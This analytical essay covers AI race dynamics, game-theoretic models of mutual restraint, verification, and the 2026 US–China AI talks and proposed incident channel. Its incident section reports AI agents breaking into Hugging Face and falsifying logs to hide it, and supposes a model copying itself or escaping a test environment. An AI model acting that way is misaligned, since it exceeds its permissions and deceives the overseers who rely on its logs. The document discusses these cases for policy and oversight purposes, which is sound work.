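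The lag may not stay constant either. If A is 12 months of ordinary progress away from some level of AI and B is 19 months away, B lags by seven months. If AI now doubles A's speed but not B's, A gets there in six months and B still takes 19, so the lag grows to 13 months. METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence that this could happen in practice, although Chinese developers may also be speeding up. A forecaster who uses last year's average lag could therefore underestimate how much time an American delay would gain.

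### More than two jurisdictions

Universal restraint quickly becomes less likely as the number of jurisdictions grows. If each of five has an 80% chance of restraining its developers and they decide independently, the chance that all five do so is 0.8^5, or 33%. For the joint chance to reach 90%, each would need a chance of about 98%.

A common cause can raise the chance that all five jurisdictions restrain their developers, because it makes restraint in different places more likely to happen together. Suppose there is an even chance of a serious, widely known accident. Each jurisdiction has a 95% chance of restraint if the accident happens and 65% if it doesn't, so the average is still 80%, but the chance that all five show restraint rises to 44%.

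But a slowdown may not need all five. A jurisdiction can undermine it only if its developers would reach the level before the delayed leader does. Suppose the five would get there in years 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 without restraint, and restraint would delay each by three years. The leader would then arrive in year 7, so the two slowest jurisdictions make no difference. The chance that the other three all restrain their developers is 0.8^3, or 51%. With a ten-year delay like the one in Plan A, the leader would arrive in year 14, and all five would matter. A plan for a longer slowdown therefore has to include more countries.

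The same reasoning applies within a jurisdiction. Delays by Anthropic and OpenAI postpone the forecast date for the United States only until another American developer catches up. A forecaster who counts the United States as restrained should check whether Google, Meta and xAI are waiting too.

Open-weight models make slower jurisdictions matter more to the forecast. If a developer publishes the weights of a model at the level in question, everyone with enough computing power to run it has reached that level. Publishing a slightly weaker model also helps followers, because they can build on it instead of training their own from scratch. If an open release moved the two slowest jurisdictions from years 8 and 10 to year 6, all five would matter even for a three-year delay. But training a better model still requires chips, so a country with few data centres could remain years behind.

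Relocation weakens legal restraint in a similar way. If a company could move its staff and computing elsewhere and resume work after 18 months, a three-year ban in A would delay its AI model by only 18 months. In the two-country model, A's expected gain would fall from 1 + 2q years to 1 + 0.5q, so even complete cooperation from B would achieve much less. Export controls and investment reviews can make moving harder, and Beijing's reversal of the Manus sale shows that a government may act even after a company has moved. Relocation matters less for voluntary restraint, because a company that wants to wait has no reason to leave, though its impatient employees might still join a competitor.

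### When a short timeline changes the norms

A forecast can also change the norms it assumes. After METR's report, some people who shortened their timelines called for restraint. Lifland and colleagues wanted an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that the AI researcher Paul Christiano also wanted a pause, until alignment and security were in much better shape. If developers listen, a forecast that assumes development at full speed will turn out too early because people believed it. Thezvi also notes that collective action by labs or governments would lengthen timelines, although he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% to begin with.

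Anthropic decided to put off its next training run within weeks of METR's report, but OpenAI had already delayed training in September after a security failure, so the timing alone cannot show that forecasts changed anyone's conduct. The evidence since then is mixed. Thezvi's *AI #197* describes a second essay by Amodei on pacing AI, unilateral steps by Anthropic, and OpenAI's move to allow some form of embedded evaluators, but it also covers a new frontier model from OpenAI, GPT 6.2 Astra.

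Short timelines can also weaken restraint, because they make winning the race look more valuable and leave legislators little time. In the forum post *AGI Timelines in Governance*, simeon_c (2022) gave a 70% chance that national policy would not have strong positive effects if AGI came before 2030, since raising awareness and passing laws take years. In that case, the post recommended working with the few companies already at the frontier. Events in autumn 2026 partly fit this prediction. American developers changed their training plans within weeks, while Congress passed nothing comparable. But Washington had needed no new law for its June order against two Anthropic models.

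If AGI comes later, today's estimates of norms may be about the wrong governments. Simeon_c gave an 80% chance that some governments would be trying to build AGI themselves by then, and thought China more likely to be in the lead than if AGI came before 2030. Forethought says that by 2035 export controls may have pushed China ahead in chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. If China took the lead, it would become country A in the two-country model. Chinese restraint alone could then delay the first AGI, while American restraint would not delay it unless China also waited.

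A forecaster should therefore estimate q separately for different periods. Forethought divides an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo of when AI will match top experts among US presidential terms, giving a 28% chance for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance that Chinese developers would match an American delay is 10% in the current term, 30% in the next and 40% after that. Weighted by the forecast, the average is about 28%, nearly three times the estimate for the current term. Someone deciding whether to delay a training run in January should use the 10%, and someone designing an institution for the 2030s should use the 40%.

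## Deciding whether to restrain development when the other side's intentions are unknown

Whether the United States should delay AI development depends on the chance that Chinese developers would match the delay (10% or 40%, for example), how much the United States would gain if both countries held back, and how much it would lose if it held back alone. Game theorists compare such results by giving each one a number, called a payoff, that represents how much a player values it.

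### Two games that differ in one payoff

Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to restrain their developers or race. The table shows A's payoffs in two versions of this choice. B's payoffs mirror them.

| A's choice | B's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 4 | 4 |
| Race | Restrain | 5 | 3 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 2 |
| Restrain | Race | 0 | 0 |

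In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whether B restrains (a payoff of 5 rather than 4) or races (2 rather than 0). B's norms cannot change A's choice, so A has no reason to study them. B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 2 when both could have had 4 by restraining.

In the assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers joint restraint but will restrain only if it expects the other to. A's estimate of B now decides everything. If p is the chance that B restrains, A can expect 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Restraint pays when

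4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3

Suppose both countries prefer joint restraint and each gives the other a 60% chance of restraining. Both race, because 60% is below the threshold for restraint. Each gets a payoff of 2 and can cite the other's racing as proof that its suspicion was right.

These payoffs are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. If racing alone were worth 3.5 instead of 3, the threshold would rise to 80%. A government that thought racing alone was equally likely to be worth 3 or 5 should use the average, 4, and then restraint would never beat racing, even if B was certain to restrain. An adviser should work out the threshold for several plausible sets of payoffs. If the estimated probability that B will restrain is above all of the thresholds or below all of them, the decision is the same whichever set is right.

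### Which game fits AI

The pessimistic view is common in writing on security. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes states that would all gain from joint restraint but have a reason to arm whatever others do, because no authority can enforce an agreement. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, also treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, but treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. A country could therefore face a stag hunt over testing standards and a prisoner's dilemma over pausing.

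In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game. For the sake of argument, they accept racing advocates' assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their survival first. Under those assumptions, they say, a state would have to avoid three dangers to benefit from winning.

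- War: a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres before the work was finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.
- Loss of control: the advantage would be decisive only if AI improved too fast for rivals to catch up, which would also leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.
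- Concentrated power: the few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country too, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

A government that believed all this would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, even over building it first itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the outcomes in the same order as the assurance game above, with 5 for joint restraint, 3 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

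Leaders may believe in AI's military advantage without believing in its dangers. Suppose a safe victory is worth 5, a catastrophe −5, and joint restraint 4. A government that sees a 20% risk of catastrophe values racing alone at 3, so it prefers joint restraint, as in an assurance game. One that sees a 5% risk values racing alone at 4.5, so it would race even if the other side held back, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If the other payoffs stay the same, the preference switches at a risk of 10%. Two governments facing the same technology can therefore be in different games because they estimate the risk differently. Evidence that Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI helps to show which game they think they are in.

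Even a government worried about losing control of a superintelligence may race to build one. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the United States will build. It would wait only if it thought the chance of China building one was below 10%.

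A government might also prefer a race to joint restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe players get 2 each per round and two safe players get 1 each, an arrangement called Deadlock. But unsafe players may lose everything at the end. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding the loss, so joint safety is better only if the risk of that loss is above about 13%. The Chinese advisers who said development was paramount may see AI this way, as may American officials who want to win the race. If so, evidence about the danger might change their minds, but reassurance about the other side's intentions would not.

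### Beliefs about the other side's beliefs

In an assurance game, B restrains only if it wants joint restraint and also expects A to restrain. Suppose A is 90% sure that B wants joint restraint, but thinks there is only a 65% chance that B trusts A enough to restrain. The chance that B restrains is then 0.9 × 0.65, or 58.5%, which is too low for A to risk restraint, so A races. If B makes the same calculation about A, both race even though each is 90% sure that the other wants joint restraint.

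American advisers therefore need to know what Chinese officials think of both AI and American intentions. Amodei's essay asked for slower progress and tighter chip controls, which may have made Chinese officials worry more about AI and trust Americans less.

*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) analyses an assurance game in which each player might be facing a "bad" opponent that always acts aggressively. With the payoffs used here, A can restrain only if it thinks the chance that B is bad is no more than one third. If either country thinks its opponent is more likely than that to be bad, it races. The other can predict this, so it races too, even if neither is bad.

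If both sides' fears are below one third, joint restraint becomes possible, but they may still race because each may expect the other to. Better information about B's wishes can therefore make restraint possible without bringing it about. B also has to know that A has this information.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that in repeated games, two sides eventually cooperate after errors that both can see, but errors that only one side knows about can trap them in permanent conflict. For example, suppose that Anthropic delays a training run, and officials in Beijing take this as cover for a secret project and speed up China's own work. Americans who don't know about the misreading will think the acceleration was unprovoked.

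Researchers disagree about how common conflicts are between states that both want only security. The political scientist Andrew Kydd concluded from a model with a single encounter that such conflicts are probably a small share of the total, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that when the encounter is repeated, they can be common even if misperceptions are very rare. Their version seems closer to AI competition, which involves many encounters, one for each AI model and each export rule.

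### What the race models assume and find

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors will give up to win. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

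A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e is the enmity between the teams, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Conditions | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
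|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, skill matters a lot (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, skill matters little (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The risk of disaster is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them win. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a lead of 0.7 means a 30% risk of disaster and a lead of 0.1 means a 90% risk, so rivals who learn that they are close take the greatest risks. Lower enmity reduces the risk whatever the teams know, and having fewer teams usually reduces it too.

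Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, included luck in their model, so the weaker side can sometimes win. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance almost guarantees victory. In highly decisive races, they too found that public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge. In less decisive races, public knowledge was safer because states that learned they were far apart in capability competed less.

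One of their historical examples is the launch of Sputnik, which showed the United States that it was close behind in space and led it to speed up its work. Another is South Africa's secret nuclear weapons program, which did not set off a race. Their example of harm from secrecy is the missile gap, when the Soviet Union hid how far behind it was. They also argue that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as physicists grew surer that a bomb would work. American, German and Soviet scientists published important results on fission early on, but by 1942 the American and British governments were confident of success.

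AI is closer to the public case than the bomb was, since developers release AI systems that anyone can test. If a seven-month gap looks small and developers come to believe they know the route to superintelligence, the model predicts a dangerous race. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could also cause such a race, even if the hype is wrong.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states that can each use a risky technology at once or wait until they understand it better. A state far behind tends to give up, but one that is moderately behind a bitter rival will gamble. Catching up can therefore make the race safer, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a close race is the most dangerous kind. The results differ partly because waiting brings knowledge in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, so a state that has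 caught up has less need to gamble.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can lead to more disasters. In one example with low enmity, both states always used the most powerful version available if its risk of disaster was below about 17% per attempt. Above about 20%, they could both hold back until the follower caught up. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore start a race. When the temptation was moderate, the model became an assurance game, in which each state held back only if it expected the other to.

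All three models assume that each side already knows how hostile the other is. The warning about information drawn from them covers capabilities, such as who is ahead and by how much, not intentions. In an assurance game, evidence that B wants restraint makes restraint safer for A. Evidence that B will race may end A's restraint, but A would otherwise have been restraining itself alone. American and Chinese developers would reveal intentions if they told each other what test result would make them stop a training run. Comparing unreleased models would instead reveal capabilities, and the developers might discover that they were nearly level.

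### What verification changes

Verification means checking that another party is keeping a commitment. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of catching B's cheating early enough for A to resume racing without loss. If A restrains and B races, A now gets 2 half the time and 0 the other half, so the average payoff of restraining alone rises from 0 to 1. Restraint pays when

4p + 1(1 − p) > 2 + p, which means p > 1/2

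The two countries that gave each other a 60% chance of restraining can now both restrain, although neither trusts the other more than before. Inspections also make cheating less attractive. A country caught racing alone ends up in a race, which is worth 2, so the average payoff from cheating falls from 3 to 2.5. Including this effect lowers the threshold for restraint to 40%.

Timely detection can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone was worth 5 and joint restraint 4. If inspectors have more than a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat in time, the average payoff from racing alone falls below 4. Someone who thinks AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma therefore has more reason to ask what inspectors could detect than to give up on agreements.

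Katzke and Futerman instead say that verification leaves the payoffs as they are but makes cheating visible, so that neither side expects to gain from it. They also argue that verification can be far from perfect and still work, because the confidence each side needs falls as joint restraint becomes more valuable compared with a race. In their example, if the payoffs in their table are read in the order their argument requires, joint restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a joint race 1 and restraining alone 0. Restraint is then the better choice for a side that sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will also restrain.

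That optimism depends on inspectors being able to find a forbidden project without learning too much else. Katzke and Futerman take this problem from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance often reveals enough to threaten a state's security. Arms control works best for a technology that is easy to tell apart from civilian ones and that the economy does not yet depend on.

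Katzke and Futerman think the development of superintelligence could be monitored because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. They accept that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing. A more immediate difficulty in 2026 is that frontier developers train their most advanced models as commercial products. An inspector therefore can't identify a forbidden training run by its military purpose and would need a limit that applies to every run, such as a cap on computing.

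The race models also suggest that inspectors who reported each side's progress might reveal that the race was close and so encourage both sides to cut corners. Ideally, inspectors would report only whether anyone had exceeded the limit.

### Commitments that need little trust

The table compares three ways for A to begin, using the payoffs of the assurance game.

| Commitment | What A has to believe | Main weakness |
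|---|---|---|
| Unilateral step | More than a 50% chance that B prefers joint restraint | B may not see the step or may misread it |
| Conditional pledge | Little about B's wishes, if A can see B stop before it has to stop itself | Each side may wait for the other |
| Monitored limit | More than a 50% chance that B will comply, if inspectors catch half of all cheating in time | Inspections may reveal secrets |

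Restraining unilaterally requires less trust than the original game because B can respond to A's choice. If A visibly restrains, a B that prefers joint restraint will follow, since it gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing. If A races, B races too and A gets 2. A should therefore restrain first if 4r > 2, where r is the chance that B prefers joint restraint. This means r must exceed 50%, but A no longer has to guess what B believes about it. If there is a 20% chance that B mistakes the restraint for racing, the threshold rises to 62.5%. Letting outsiders confirm a delay therefore makes it less risky, because B is less likely to misread it.

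A country that is well ahead can pause briefly and keep most of its lead. A two-month delay, for example, uses up less than a third of a seven-month lead. But giving up so little may not convince anyone that the country is trustworthy. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd later used Mikhail Gorbachev's military withdrawals from Europe as an example, because an expansionist Soviet leader would not have made them.

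Experiments give this theory partial support. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong evidence that signals worked in the direction he predicted. But *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022), a survey experiment, found that Americans readily believed another state's aggressive moves and doubted its conciliatory ones. Mobilising even a small part of an army seemed hostile to them. If officials react as the public did, delaying one training run will do little to build trust, and accelerating one could undo whatever trust exists.

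A conditional pledge avoids the danger of restraining alone. If A promises to stop if B does, B can choose between joint restraint, worth 4, and a joint race, worth 2. If B knows A is in an assurance game, it has reason to believe the promise, because A would also rather restrain jointly than race alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would gain by breaking the promise once B had stopped, so B should not believe it. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change this when states think their survival is at stake.

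A pledge to stop development "if others do" gives everyone a reason to wait, so it works better with a date and an agreed test of whether the others have stopped. The pledge should also define who the others are, because if it depends on every frontier developer, one company that refuses can keep all the rest from stopping.

A monitored limit can be narrower than a full pause. For example, the two countries might cap the computing used in a single training run and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Each would lose less if the other cheated, because its own developers would still be working. But the limit would also reduce the danger less, particularly if smaller runs began to produce more powerful models.

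A country that is behind may want something in return for accepting such a limit. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the trailing country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can enforce itself, because a side that withdraws loses what the other provides. But when the rewards of leading are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is of certain sizes. It would also require the United States to change its policy. Washington now restricts chip exports to China without offering to lift the controls if Chinese developers hold back, so those developers have little to gain by promising restraint.

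## Negotiating across different norms: the US–China talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed that their governments would hold talks about AI and warn each other of serious incidents, though neither promised to slow development. Each government was unsure what the other meant by AI safety, and much of that uncertainty remained after the agreements.

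### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024. China's foreign ministry put its department for North America and Oceania in charge, with technical agencies in support. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing seemed to see the talks partly as a way to stabilise relations with Washington. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the US side and treated AI as a matter of national security and technology governance.

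No second round followed. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Four days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The US government issued no matching statement, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the trade negotiations with China, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a wider agenda. He wanted a "race to the top" on safety and said the two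 sides should "check brakes before setting off", according to the AI Safety in China newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks. That period had ended by 21 July, when Reuters reported that the first official round under Trump was still only planned, according to Asia Times (2026). Xi made a state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed.

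### "Super Intelligence" and "AI"

The table compares the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
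| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The two names mean mostly the same thing. Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. A channel limited to superintelligence in the usual sense would have nothing to report yet. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and it kept its own wording in the Chinese text. The difference could cause trouble if a later agreement used these terms to define which systems it covered.

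The two governments disagreed about what the talks should cover. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China wanted the same. Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents* reports that Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, he also asked the two countries to draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. The US restricts chip exports to China, so it could hardly accept that request as an agenda for safety talks.

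The day after the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that, because it led China by at least a year, he was not looking to share its technology (Jamaica Gleaner, *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel*, 2026). Neither government's text mentions training, computing limits or delays. The September agreement therefore provides almost no evidence about whether Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did.

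### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American description of the talks so far. He said the two countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). This agenda was broader than the one he had described in May and closer to what Xie had asked for.

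Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese state news agency that Xi called on the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep AI under human control. Nothing suggests that Trump had changed his mind about slowing down since September.

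It is unclear whether officials held a separate AI session in November. The Korea Times had taken the promised exchange to mean the meeting between Trump and Xi, in which case both governments kept their promise. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* similarly reports that Bessent expected the leaders' meeting to advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* mentions no other AI session, although it reports that officials held the first meeting of a new trade board by video on 13 November. China's commerce ministry announced that meeting, so it would probably have announced an AI session too, though an unannounced one is still possible.

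The visible results were small. The Straits Times says that since the September summit the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a way to notify each other about incidents, and that it remained unclear what this would cover and how it would work. That commitment is weaker than the one in the September texts, in which both governments agreed to establish a channel.

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contains two different commitments, one covering "any military decisions" and the other only "major military actions". A drone that chose a single target by itself would break the first but might not break the second. The Chinese wording that Rediff quotes contains nothing specific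 about the military. Until Beijing confirms the commitment, a forecaster should treat it as one participant's account of a conversation.

### What an incident channel requires

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted in September that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. VOA, an American government-funded broadcaster, asked several specialists what would make the channel work. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said that companies would first have to report serious incidents to their own governments, which would then need a shared threshold for passing them on. He also said the channel would need technical staff and protection for sensitive information. Differences between American and Chinese norms complicate all of these points.

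State law imposes the incident-reporting duties in California and, from January, New York, but the federal government would run the channel. The federal body that knows most about testing frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), relies on voluntary arrangements with developers.

Chinese officials can demand information from companies more easily than US officials can, but they may ask about different events. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended July's World AI Conference in Shanghai for Asia Society, heard from people close to China's regulators that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. A developer used to reporting banned content may have no routine for reporting a model that tried to escape its test environment.

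Companies in both countries can only report what they notice. VOA notes that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A developer that relied on its own records could therefore miss such an incident and, in good faith, report nothing.

**A shared threshold.** Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The table below applies both tests to two events reported by VOA and two hypothetical ones.

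| Event | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Probably not |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian government health portal | No, because it happened in a third country | Probably not |
| An agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers and shuts them down | Yes | Yes |
| A model copies itself inside its developer's own network | No | No |

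The last event might worry a safety researcher most, but neither test would cover it. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would include accidents and unexpected behaviour during research as well as deliberate attacks. Her broader definition would cover the copying model, but it would also require a developer to tell its government, and then a foreign one, about experiments that had harmed nobody.

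Chinese experts have proposed other additions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed AI-enabled fraud among the high-risk issues for cooperation and wanted the two countries to exchange methods for detecting deepfakes. If Beijing asked for warnings about fake videos that could cause unrest, American officials might think it wanted help with censorship. Chinese officials might conclude that Washington wanted to leave out the failures of American companies' models if it asked only about hackers and terrorists.

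**People who understand the warning**

Asia Society's *Pragmatic Roadmap* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments: the officials who know most about testing AI have little power over it. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, cannot stop a model's release. In April the White House removed its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations. Bessent has Trump's backing, but his small Treasury staff would have to coordinate many better-informed agencies.

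China's safety institute, CnAISDA, leaves testing to its member institutions. One of them, the Beijing Academy of AI, is on an American export blacklist, which would make the academy's participation awkward. The foreign ministry represents China abroad but lacks the rank to direct the internet regulator, the police or the army. A technically accurate warning could therefore reach a Chinese diplomat who didn't understand it, or an expert who had no power to act on it.

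**Protection of secrets.** A useful warning might describe what a model did, how it got into a system and which weakness it used. These details would help the other country defend itself, but would also reveal what the model could do and how to attack systems with the same weakness.

American policy makes it particularly hard to agree on a shared threshold. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough for government review, so American officials could not tell their Chinese counterparts what the threshold was. Chinese researchers have argued that outsiders cannot assess a model properly without access to it. That argument can sound in Washington like an attempt to obtain American technology.

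Even a small loss of information at each stage leaves few warnings at the end. Suppose countries A and B each have ten serious incidents in a year. The percentages below are invented.

| | Developers notice | Of these, developers report | Of these, the government passes on | Warnings sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80% | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| Country B | 80% | 90% | 80% | About 6 |

B looks three times as accident-prone as A because its developers and officials are more open. Even if A's government passed on everything it received, it would send only four warnings. Neither side should therefore treat few warnings as evidence that the other's laboratories are safe, and B's officials need assurance that A will not use their candour against them.

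### A shared vocabulary of risk

Graylin reports a proposal from a session on AGI cooperation at the Shanghai conference. Its supporters argued that China and the United States could keep their own AI rules and begin by agreeing on categories of incident, a form for reporting incidents and thresholds for deciding which are urgent. They borrowed the idea from private international law, which lets courts handle cross-border disputes even though countries have different laws.

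Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also recommended talks on terminology and frameworks for describing risk. She warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. She suggested that the two governments reduce that danger by practising responses to hypothetical incidents, together or in parallel.

A shared vocabulary would avoid part of the *anquan* problem, because officials could report an incident without classifying it as a matter of "safety" or "security". They could record which system was involved, what it did, whether anyone had told it to, what harm followed and whether it was still running. Officials who ranked AI risks quite differently could fill in the same form, but their priorities would matter again when they had to agree on how urgent each type of incident was.

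Graylin's precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for their warships and aircraft when they met at sea. He points out that the two sides expected to remain adversaries. Both navies could see a near collision and complain if the other side broke the rules, but when an AI model misbehaves inside a company, the other country may never find out. A common form would make honest reports easier to understand but wouldn't make anyone send them.

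### Are such talks worth holding?

According to a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, critics say that Beijing has long dissembled in arms control and in communication between the two militaries, and that it will use AI talks as cover for complaints about export controls. They add that foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led China's delegation in Geneva, and that neither side could easily verify an agreement.

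In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. If Chinese leaders keep using silence to show displeasure, an AI hotline could also fail in the kind of crisis the two governments built it for.

The criticism of the Geneva delegation is weaker. Diplomats and White House officials led the American side too, and Asia Society attributes the channel's collapse mainly to a lack of technical capacity and authority on both sides. The channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington, so a Chinese official could make much the same complaint about American unreliability. Graylin found people in Shanghai who were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

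The Shenzhen meeting was a small test of the prediction about export controls. Washington had just tightened its chip rules, so Beijing had an obvious reason to complain. In its account of the meeting, Beijing called for coordination on AI risks and did not mention chips. That counts somewhat against the critics, but Beijing had already objected publicly two days earlier and may have wanted a friendly summit. In July, Chinese contacts had most often told Graylin that they wanted Washington to remove companies from its sanctions and export-control lists.

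People also disagree about what the Geneva talks achieved. The AI Safety in China newsletter credits them with producing the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons, whereas ChinaFile's contributor says they made no meaningful progress and cites the Lima understanding separately as grounds for hope. The understanding shows that the two governments can agree on wording, but it is weak evidence of restraint because neither is known to have given up a weapon or delayed a programme to comply.

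Supporters of talks mostly make modest claims for them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the September results might be close to the most that relations would allow. He thought cooperation was harder because China was near enough to the frontier to believe it could catch up. But he said dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University said the most realistic goal was for the two countries to discuss how each saw the risks and what each could do about them at home.

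Such a conversation could be valuable even without concessions. In an assurance game, each side needs to know whether the other wants joint restraint, and officials can ask directly. They will learn little from prepared statements, which either side can make regardless of its intentions. They may learn more from whom each side sends. If Beijing sent Yi Zeng or engineers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, it would be taking technical risk more seriously than it did in Geneva. If Washington sent only Treasury officials, Chinese observers could reasonably suspect that it saw the talks as an extension of trade policy.

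Specific questions would reveal more. VOA's experts said that an exchange about recent incidents would show that both governments were serious. American officials would give up little by describing the Hugging Face attack, because the details are already public. If either government described an incident that the other had never heard of, that would be much stronger evidence, because it would be giving up a secret.

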